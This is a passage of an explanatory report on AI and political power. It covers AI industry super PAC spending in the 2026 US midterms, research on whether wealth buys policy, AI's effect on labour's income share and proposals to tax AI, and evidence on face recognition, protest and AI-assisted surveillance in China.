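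Much of the advertising never mentioned AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found money from Leading the Future behind both an ad praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" (Trump's movement) and one calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Voters could not tell from these ads that AI policy was the reason for them.

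Published totals for the spending differ widely, mostly because they cover different groups and periods:

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, up to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests, reported on 5 November | Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* |
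| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency groups together | White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* |

About $170 million of the last figure came from the cryptocurrency industry, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. The two middle figures come from different trackers, which may not classify the same groups as AI groups. In Gage's total, supporters of stronger rules and the populists spent $44.4 million, and the Leading the Future side spent $27.9 million. According to Fortune (2026), nearly $28 million of the $44.4 million had been spent by late June, when Guardrails Alliance was only weeks old.

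Leading the Future raised far more than it spent on federal candidates. The committee put its fundraising for the second half of 2025 at $125 million (NOTUS, 2026), while its federal filings showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The committee's figure included affiliated nonprofits, which do not appear in those filings. By November 2026 the filings also showed $125 million from its main donors, a separate total from the committee's 2025 figure. The network finished with just over $20 million unspent.

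### Winners, losers and the Democratic wave

By Gage's count, Leading the Future's candidates lost all three of its competitive general-election contests, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. Most of its winning candidates had safe seats. Estimates of its spending on Graham in South Carolina range from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in press reports. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Alliance for a Better Future backed losing Republicans in the Senate races in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas.

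All of the populist groups' targets lost, six for Tomorrow Together and five for Guardrails Alliance. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten targets in total. Nine were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. A swing to the Democrats could therefore explain every defeat except that of Gomez, who was a Democrat.

Public First's results show the influence of party particularly well, because the network backed candidates from both parties. Gage lists four Democrats it backed in notable general-election races, and all four won. Of the five Republicans she lists, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If the network's money had been decisive, its Republicans should have done better.

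The main Republican Senate group spent far more and also mostly backed losing candidates. Of the $345.1 million it spent in races decided by mid-November, only 3% supported winners, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). For its Democratic counterpart, the figure was 100%. This difference is weak evidence that Democratic spending was more effective than Republican spending.

Measuring the effect of money requires estimating what would have happened without it. Suppose a Republican won her district by four points last time and the country has since moved eight points towards the Democrats, so she would be expected to lose by four. If an AI group spends $1 million supporting her and she loses by two, the money may have gained her two points, or she may have been a good candidate. Such differences between candidates might average out over hundreds of races, but the AI groups entered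 few competitive ones. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. White describes a strategy of giving small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards allies and makes the group look powerful. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political network, claimed a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

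Primaries are a somewhat better test because all the candidates belong to one party. The most expensive was in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, ran for the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's supporters did not get a nominee who shared their views. Their spending may even have hurt their cause, because it made AI a more visible issue, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

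### Does wealth buy policy?

Losing elections does not prove that wealthy people fail to get the policies they want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared opinion with policy directly. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 on which surveys had recorded Americans' views by income, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. Their model estimates the separate influence of three groups:

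chance of adoption = a constant + 0.03 × (support among people with middle incomes) + 0.76 × (support among the affluent) + 0.56 × (net support from interest groups)

With the other two kinds of support held constant, the views of people with middle incomes made almost no difference to whether a change became policy. A change that a fifth of affluent people favoured became policy about 18% of the time, compared with 45% when four-fifths favoured it.

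The main objection is that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same proposals in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. When two groups' opinions are so closely correlated, it is also hard to tell from a statistical model whose opinion mattered.

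Counting majorities has its own weakness, because it treats a gap between 51% and 49% like one between 80% and 20%. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens looked at proposals on which support among affluent and middle-income Americans differed by more than ten points, and found that policy followed the affluent but not the middle. The critics have shown that ordinary Americans usually get what they want about as often as the affluent do, but not that this would continue if the two groups' interests diverged.

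AI is hard for either side of this debate to use as evidence. The "affluent" in Gilens and Page had household incomes at the 90th percentile, about $146,000 in 2012, so they were far less wealthy than donors such as Marc Andreessen. The wealthy donors of 2026 also disagreed with each other, and those who wanted stronger rules agreed with most of the public. A new AI law would therefore not show that voters had prevailed over wealthy donors.

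The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will provide a clearer test of whether voters can overrule the funders of both networks. Preempting state AI laws without setting strong federal rules would be a victory for Leading the Future's donors, even though their candidates lost. Binding limits that both networks' funders opposed would be much better evidence that voters can overrule them. Gilens and Page also found that most proposed policy changes fail, even popular ones. This protects AI companies from new federal rules, but it also protects state laws from preemption.

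AGI could change the contest in two ways. First, it could affect local voters' power over AI companies. In 2026 the companies still needed land, power lines and local permits, so a few thousand voters in a town could stop a project. AGI would not by itself remove that need, but companies could build in countries where residents have no vote. Second, AGI could increase the money available for campaigns. AI super PACs' spending in 2026 was less than 1% of the more than $11 billion spent on political advertising. If AGI moved a large part of national income to the owners of AI, they could outspend everyone else in every race, year after year. The 2026 results are not evidence of what would happen then.

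## Who receives the income from AI, and proposals to tax it

How much income AI moves from workers to owners depends mainly on how easily machines can do the work without them. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk paid $50,000 a year with an AI service that costs $10,000. The clerk loses $50,000, the AI company takes in $10,000, and the firm can keep the other $40,000 as profit or pass it to customers in lower prices. But machines can also raise wages, as when a builder pays more for someone who can run an excavator than for someone with a shovel.

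### Whose share grows when capital grows

Economists use the word capital for machines, software, buildings and everything else besides labour that goes into production. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how readily firms swap capital for labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms increase the capital they use per worker by σ%. When σ is constant and competition sets the pay of both, a simple rule links σ to the income shares:

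capital share ÷ labour share = a constant × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, and more capital per worker raises the capital share. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and more capital per worker raises the labour share instead, because workers become scarce relative to the equipment they operate.

Take an economy where workers receive 60% of income, so the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. Capital per worker then grows tenfold. With σ at 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, which multiplies the ratio by 2.15 and brings it to 1.44. The labour share is then 1/(1 + 1.44), or about 41%. The same calculation for other values of σ gives:

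| σ | Labour share afterwards | Total income | Workers' income | Capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 3.1 times as high | 2.1 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 0.7 | 80% | 2.0 times as high | 2.6 times as high | Slightly lower |

Workers' income more than doubles in every row, even where their share falls to 41%. A falling labour share therefore means that owners' income is growing faster than workers', but workers' income may still be growing. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share when σ exceeds 1, but lowers wages only when σ exceeds about 3.

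In the last row, owners have ten times as much capital and earn slightly less from it. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compares them to the owners of oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new well earns more, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it.

Most evidence puts σ below 1. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias and two common problems of method. Oberfield and Raval's estimate for the United States, cited in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), is 0.5 to 0.7. For AI, *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) estimates an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI and the combination of skilled workers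 and their equipment. So AI has slightly increased the value of skilled work so far, at least for the economy as a whole.

These estimates describe machines that needed people to run them. As Trammell puts it, extra hammers are of little use without extra hands, but a robot that can swing a hammer supplies its own. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) models this by adding machines to the labour force. If machines can do nine times as much work as all people together, people do a tenth of the work and receive about a tenth of the pay. At 99 times as much, they receive a hundredth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also finds that labour's share of the economy shrinks towards nothing as computing power grows. Wages stay above zero but can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would do the same job. Both arguments assume AGI and robots that can do physical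 work.

People may still want humans to provide some services, and Korinek mentions football matches, religious services, therapy and childcare, as well as laws that require judges to be human. Yet according to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model of sufficiently advanced automation. To prevent that, people would have to keep spending a large part of their growing incomes on human services. By then, owners of capital would have most of the income, so everyone else's wages would depend on what those owners wanted to buy.

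### Wages on the way to AGI

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages might change before machines can do everything. It breaks work into very small tasks and assumes that machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. Each advance pushes workers into the remaining tasks, where their competition lowers wages. Meanwhile, firms build more machines, which makes workers in the remaining tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether firms automate tasks or build machines faster.

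| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
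| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After wages collapse, a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. The paper's starting values imply that wages fall to a little over a third of their initial level. Meanwhile, output grows by 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario.

Low estimates of σ don't rule this out. Korinek and Suh set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, so at any given level of automation, capital and labour complement each other until shortly before the collapse. An economist who measured σ in those years would get a low estimate, as economists do today. The lack of widespread job losses by mid-2026 doesn't distinguish the scenarios either, because wages rise at first in the baseline AGI scenario too.

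The figures illustrate a mechanism and do not forecast its timing, since Korinek and Suh chose the speed of automation. Small changes to the model also change the results greatly. If a tenth of income goes to things in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also speeds up research, all incomes rise, including wages. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, can keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

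Some economists reply that people will always be able to trade with machines because they will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work where their disadvantage relative to machines is smallest. Korinek accepts this but points out that comparative advantage does not determine how much people will earn. Horses still had a comparative advantage after the combustion engine was invented, but their economic value fell greatly.

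### Who owns the capital

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out the earnings of the self-employed and counts the wear and tear of machines as income, so it is lower than the 60% in the example above. The share was already falling decades before ChatGPT, so AI can explain at most the latest part of the decline.

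The other half of income goes to far fewer people. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell gives US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. The poorer half of the population holds half its wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house does not help produce or run AI. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

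Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest public offering ever and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of it, but founders, employees and private investors received the gains from its growth before the listing. Trammell expects this pattern to become more common, because private firms' share of American corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The only rough total for the value of the largest American AI companies comes from estimates for a bill that would give the public half of their shares. In June, those estimates valued that half at $7 trillion, which implies about $14 trillion for the whole.

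### Could the gains go to consumers instead?

AI companies may earn little profit if many of them offer equally good models. They would have to cut their prices, and the firms that use the models would have to cut theirs. In the example of the clerk, most of the $50,000 would then go to the firm's customers. There are signs of this today. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the price of AI hardware, adjusted for performance, fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still making losses in October 2026, although the companies that sell them chips and computing power were very profitable.

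Competition can eliminate unusually high profits, but investors still need a normal return or they would not build data centres. A 5% return on $1 trillion of data centres is $50 billion a year, and on $50 trillion it is $2.5 trillion. Capital's share of income can become very large without any monopoly. Competition also can't create more land. If AI and robots become cheap, Korinek thinks housing, energy and food could become relatively more expensive, and the owners of land and natural resources would collect part of the gain.

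Lower prices also do little for someone who has lost their entire income. The clerk benefits from cheaper legal advice only if she can still pay for it. Cheap AI services would make it much easier to support people without wages, but somebody would still have to support them.

### What happens to tax revenue

Most governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so they lose revenue as a share of national income when income moves from one to the other. Suppose the state takes 25% of labour income and 10% of capital income. With a labour share of 60%, it collects 0.60 × 25 + 0.40 × 10 = 19% of national income. At 41%, it collects 0.41 × 25 + 0.59 × 10, or about 16%. These rates are not far from those that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated for the United States in the 2010s in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*

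In the example with σ at 1.5, tax revenue falls from 19% to 16% of total income, but total income triples, so revenue rises to more than two and a half times its original level. Wages roughly double, so the state could pay its teachers and nurses the new wages and have money left over. It would struggle to fund itself if wages collapsed, as in the AGI scenarios, because millions of people would need support just as the taxes on their pay disappeared.

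Raising taxes on the remaining wages works only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a labour tax can ever raise:

maximum revenue as a share of national income = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of income when the labour share is 60%, 34% when it is 41%, and less than 10% when it is 10%. American governments collect about 25% of national output in taxes. Labour taxes alone could raise that much until the labour share fell to about 29%, at which point the tax rate would have to be nearly 90%.

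Dependence on labour taxes varies between countries. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali. Across the 38 mostly rich countries in the OECD's *Revenue Statistics*, personal income tax and social contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue on average, and taxes on goods and services a little under a third. Income tax also covers some capital income, so half is an upper estimate of the average dependence on labour. Chile gets around half of its tax revenue from taxes on goods and services and much less from wages. Its government would still lose money if wages collapsed, because people would buy less.

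The companies whose taxes would replace this revenue currently pay little. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta and 2.4% for Microsoft, compared with an official corporate rate of 21%. These three companies, together with Amazon and Nvidia, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Companies that make losses, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, pay no federal corporate income tax.

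### What the main proposals would tax

Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes on AI, from water fees for data centres to a tax on layoffs. Most of the public debate is about six ideas:

| Proposal | What it taxes | Who pays first | How to avoid it | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Owning or using robots | Firms that use them | Call the machine something else, or produce abroad | Investment in useful machines |
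| Token tax | The text and other data that AI models process | AI companies or their customers | Use foreign models, or run a free model privately | Firms' choice between AI and other methods |
| Consumption tax | Household spending | Shoppers | Buy abroad or off the books | The choice between buying a service and doing it yourself |
| Capital tax | Profits or wealth | Companies and investors | Move profits abroad or understate assets | Saving and investment |
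| Public ownership | Existing shares, if the state takes them | Shareholders | Move the company abroad before the law takes effect | Future investment, if investors expect it to happen again |
| Citizen dividend | Nothing, because it is a way to spend money | Whoever pays the tax behind it | Depends on that tax | Possibly willingness to work |

A robot tax has to define what counts as a robot. A welding arm clearly does, but self-service checkouts and spreadsheets also replace work that people once did. South Korea avoided this problem in 2017 by reducing a tax break for automation in general, a change that newspapers called the first robot tax. Economists disagree about whether such a tax would help. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite one study finding that taxing robots can be the best policy while workers in routine jobs are still in the labour force, and another finding that the best policy could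 be either a tax or a subsidy.

A token tax is easier to apply to AI that has no body, but tokens are a poor measure of economic harm. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and developers decide how much text goes into each one, so they could reduce their tax by making tokens longer. Senator Mark Kelly's bill instead uses units of 10 kilobytes of data, which Leahey (2026) considers an odd way to price computing. Ten kilobytes is about 1,700 words, so an AI-written legal memo that replaces an afternoon of a lawyer's work could count as one unit, while a ten-megabyte video that replaces nobody's work could count as a thousand.

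The more basic objection is that a token tax can lead firms to choose a more expensive way of doing a task. If AI does a task for $100 that a clerk would do for $110, a 20% tax raises the price of AI to $120. The firm keeps the clerk, and the economy spends $10 more than necessary on the task. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax AI services only when households buy them and exempt businesses. But most people who want a token tax want it because businesses are replacing workers, and under this exemption a bank that replaced a thousand clerks with AI would not pay the tax.

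The efficiency argument also depends on the clerk being able to find other work. If she would otherwise be unemployed, the economy loses much less than $110 by keeping her in the job, since nobody else needs her time. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz make a related case for taxing technology that replaces labour. Where redistribution is difficult, such a tax can encourage firms to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. They acknowledge that this stops working once AI has severely reduced the value of labour. A tax on AI use by businesses might therefore help workers for a while, but it would not be a lasting replacement for the income tax.

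### Taxing consumption first and capital later

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes while labour declines. Owners can receive their income in many forms and many countries, but they pay the tax when they spend it. A constant consumption tax also doesn't discourage saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or later. A consumption tax that replaced all existing US taxes would have to add about 37.5% to prices.

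Poor households spend most of their income, so a consumption tax alone takes a larger share of their income than of rich households' income. Korinek and Lockwood would offset this by paying everyone the same amount. Suppose the tax is 20% and everyone receives $5,000. Someone who spends $20,000 pays $4,000 in tax and gains $1,000 overall, while someone who spends $200,000 pays $40,000 and loses $35,000. Because the tax applies where the consumer lives, countries that buy AI from abroad could also collect it. But foreign governments can object. Canada planned a tax on the digital revenue of large, mostly American, technology companies and dropped it in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks.

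The main political weakness of a consumption tax is that it doesn't touch wealth until somebody spends it. A billionaire can own newspapers and AI companies and give millions to super PACs without paying much more consumption tax than a person with one large house. Korinek and Lockwood analyze how to raise and share money efficiently, but anyone who mainly fears the owners' political power has a reason to tax capital directly, even if this reduces investment.

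Korinek and Lockwood also support taxing rents, which are profits above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. If a company would have built its model for a 10% return but earns 50% because it has no rivals, the government could in theory tax away the other 40 points and the company would still have built the model. But the government can't easily tell a rent from a reward for risk. For every AI company that makes a 50% return, several may have failed, and investors accepted that risk only because of the possible profit.

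Their advice changes if AGI systems themselves accumulate resources and use them for purposes other than human consumption, because taxing what people buy would then miss most of the economy. They compare taxing AGI capital to harvesting a growing forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their simple model, the best annual tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4%. At that rate, the state would collect $4 trillion a year from $100 trillion of AGI capital. This part of the analysis is the furthest from any existing economy, because AI systems cannot currently own property.

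### Public shares and payments to citizens

Instead of taxing AI companies' profits every year, a government could own part of the companies. Under a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026, the largest AI companies would hand over half of their stock as a single tax payment (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The shares would go into a public fund that would pay dividends and provide money for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports an estimated value of $7 trillion for the fund. An annual dividend of 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American.

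However, loss-making companies don't pay dividends, and large technology companies typically pay out far less than 5% of their value a year. To pay everyone $1,000, the fund would probably have to sell shares every year or find money elsewhere. If the price of AI shares halved, the payment would halve too.

A one-time tax on existing shares appeals to economists because the companies already exist, so the tax can't stop anyone from founding them. But investors who have lost half their shares once will expect it to happen again. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood regard one-time taxes on existing capital as impractical. They prefer public funds that use tax revenue to buy shares. Such a fund would work as insurance, since it earns most if AI succeeds, when workers are also most likely to need the money. Buying $7 trillion of shares would take almost a full year of federal, state and local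 tax revenue, so a fund that pays for its shares would have to grow slowly.

Sam Altman proposed a middle course in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their value every year, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land. At that rate the fund would own half of a company after about 27 years. In May 2025, Dario Amodei suggested a smaller levy to Axios, perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn from the use of their models. On revenue of $100 billion, that would raise $3 billion, less than $10 per American. Governments would have to pass laws to enact either proposal. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) points to newer policy papers from both men's companies and argues against any AI wealth fund, partly because technology companies are so different from the oil industry behind the funds of Norway and Alaska.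 Unlike an oil field, a technology company can move abroad or lose its best engineers to a rival.

Public ownership would also give the government power over the companies. Sanders's bill would create an independent commission to manage the fund and block company decisions that harm the public. A commission that controlled half the votes at each of the leading AI companies could force them to slow down or share their technology. A president who gained control of the commission could use the same votes for personal ends. The government would have a financial reason to be lenient with companies whose profits it shared. Giving shares directly to citizens, which Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital, would avoid some of these dangers, although people in financial difficulty might soon sell their shares to the rich.

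A basic income would pay everyone a fixed amount, regardless of what AI companies earn. Luduvice and Pinheiro simulated a basic income of about $12,000 a year per person, financed by taxes on AI capital and consumption. In the simulation, low-skilled workers were better off, while skilled workers and business owners were worse off. Output shrank, and investment in AI stopped growing even though AI had become cheaper. Paying $12,000 a year to every American would cost about $4 trillion a year, roughly half of all the taxes that American governments now collect and twelve times as much as Sanders's dividend.

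That result depends on today's economy, where AI capital is small and a tax on it raises little. AGI would make that tax base much larger, so a similar basic income would require a much smaller share of national income. Whether people received that basic income would depend on whether they could still make a government pay it.

### The state of the bills

Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter of taxing the industry and also mentions plans to tax the energy that data centres use. Two more bills followed Sanders's before the midterm elections. Greg Casar introduced the first on 7 August with his fellow House Democrats Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) presents it as protection against mass unemployment from AI. The bill would tax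 tokens to fund jobs in building homes and infrastructure and in caring for children and old people, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). In September, Kelly proposed the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would tax technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" to help with job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

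None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass. He may be more open to public ownership than to new taxes, because his administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

Taxing AI is popular. Ramzanali cites an October poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another poll, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI, though they were told the money would support workers. Neither result is strong evidence of support for a general consumption tax, which the same voters would pay when they shopped.

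Governments have created new taxes in response to economic change before. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) mentions the modern income tax of the early 20th century and the value-added tax (VAT), which spread in the second half of the century, and notes that such responses sometimes came late. A VAT taxes sales at each stage of production but refunds the tax that businesses pay on their purchases, so it is in effect a tax on consumption. European countries already have a VAT and could raise the rate if revenue from labour taxes fell. The United States has none, so it would have to set one up while its main source of revenue was shrinking.

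## Face recognition and protest in China

Citizens who cannot vote a government out can still protest against it, and AI can make protest riskier. The best evidence comes from China, where local police have bought large amounts of face recognition software. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether protests led the police to buy more of this software, and whether these purchases then reduced protest.

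### Contracts, protests and weather

Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. Police who have footage of a march and a database of identity photographs can use it to identify people in the crowd. In August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, roughly the province's population.

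Beraja and colleagues found such orders among about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts with 7,837 Chinese firms that make face recognition and identified 28,023 contracts for public security, which includes the police, border control and some "smart city" offices. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports automatically. It listed 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, divided into protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. Censorship of Chinese media could have skewed these data, but the results were similar for all three kinds of event, even though some are more politically sensitive than others.

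The researchers then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, or about 18 more events in a quarter, police signed roughly 0.7 more face recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. That increase in contracts is about 0.2 standard deviations. The increase in unrest is large, since the average prefecture had between two and three events per quarter.

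A booming city might have more protests and also more money for police equipment, even if neither caused the other. Like the studies of robots and votes, this one therefore used an instrument, in this case the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home but has no obvious connection with what the police buy three months later. Weather matters much less when nobody wants to protest, so the researchers combined it with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day.

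Suppose protests break out around the country and two similar cities have different weather. If the dry city has more unrest and its police then buy more face recognition, the cities' wealth can't explain the difference. An algorithm chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, so the researchers had less freedom to pick the ones that produced a strong result.

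With this instrument the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the algorithm splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was only 0.24. Bad weather could also affect purchases in ways other than through unrest, for instance by damaging the local economy, but controlling for local output and government revenue hardly changed the result. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that unrest led to purchases, though the size of the effect is less certain.

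### Did the purchases reduce protest?

Simply counting protests after a purchase would be misleading, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect in places where the police already owned more face recognition. Their basic estimate is:

unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.01 × A − 0.23 × W × A + other local factors

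W measures how favourable the weather is to unrest, and A measures how much face recognition the police have already bought. Both are in standard deviations from the average. With an average amount of face recognition, one extra standard deviation of favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more face recognition, the increase is 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect of weather fell by more than half.

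The evidence for this second finding is weaker. The estimate of a quarter is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it passes the usual 5% test after controlling for population. The equation also implies almost no effect in average weather, so the technology seems to have prevented some outbreaks when the weather favoured them without reducing unrest generally. And because the amount of AI the police own is not random, as the weather is, a prefecture that bought a lot of it may have changed its policing in other ways too.

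Some of the study's checks make that explanation less likely. Face recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on protest, which suggests the result does not simply reflect efficient or technologically advanced local government. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. Beraja and colleagues do not believe China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

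### How surveillance makes repression cheaper

A ruler who faces protests can make concessions, punish everyone who took part, or find the few organisers. Punishing everyone takes many police officers and can turn families and bystanders against the government. Finding the organisers avoids both problems, but it used to require a large network of informers. In the late 1980s, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of about 16 million, according to *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026). At the same ratio, China would need about 25 million employees and informants.

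Face recognition software can compare footage of several marches, pick out the faces that appear in all of them, and give the police a short list of people to visit before the next one. People who expect such a visit may stay at home, so surveillance can reduce protest without many arrests. If repression becomes this easy, a ruler also has less reason to offer concessions such as a wider right to vote.

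The Chinese data fit this account. Cameras alone did not make unrest less likely, which suggests that police were limited by their ability to search the footage. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying face recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

Errors limit how selective the police can be. Suppose 500 people in a city of 5 million organise protests, and a system flags 99% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 495 organisers and about 50,000 other people. If the police punish everyone flagged, staying out of politics no longer guarantees safety, so people have less reason to stay out. To punish only the organisers, someone has to go through about 50,000 files to identify them.

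### Language models as censors and analysts

Language models can now go through those files. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a Chinese intelligence office for religious affairs had replaced "many teams of analysts" with a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Other Chinese officials used Claude to rate the political sensitivity of social media posts and to choose people for "control", which could mean closer monitoring or coercive questioning. In Mali, a single consultant to the security authorities used Claude to build a system that turned mobile phone operators' data into dossiers on individuals.

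The targets of the Chinese operations included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan organisations abroad and people who organised commemorations of the Tiananmen Square massacre, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). The operators collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings. Earlier, in February 2025, OpenAI disclosed a China-linked operation to build a tool that would monitor social media posts in Western countries and report on them to Chinese security services, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

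These cases show that security services use language models, but they don't show how well the models work for them. The figure of thousands of investigations a month measures output, and many of those investigations could be wrong. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and can see only what people do with its own models. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the Malian government ran its system on other models.

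Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that AI now also does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for censoring their own platforms, which has created a market for AI censorship tools that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell to smaller firms. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors indicate that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement, such as recognising a new joke about a leader.

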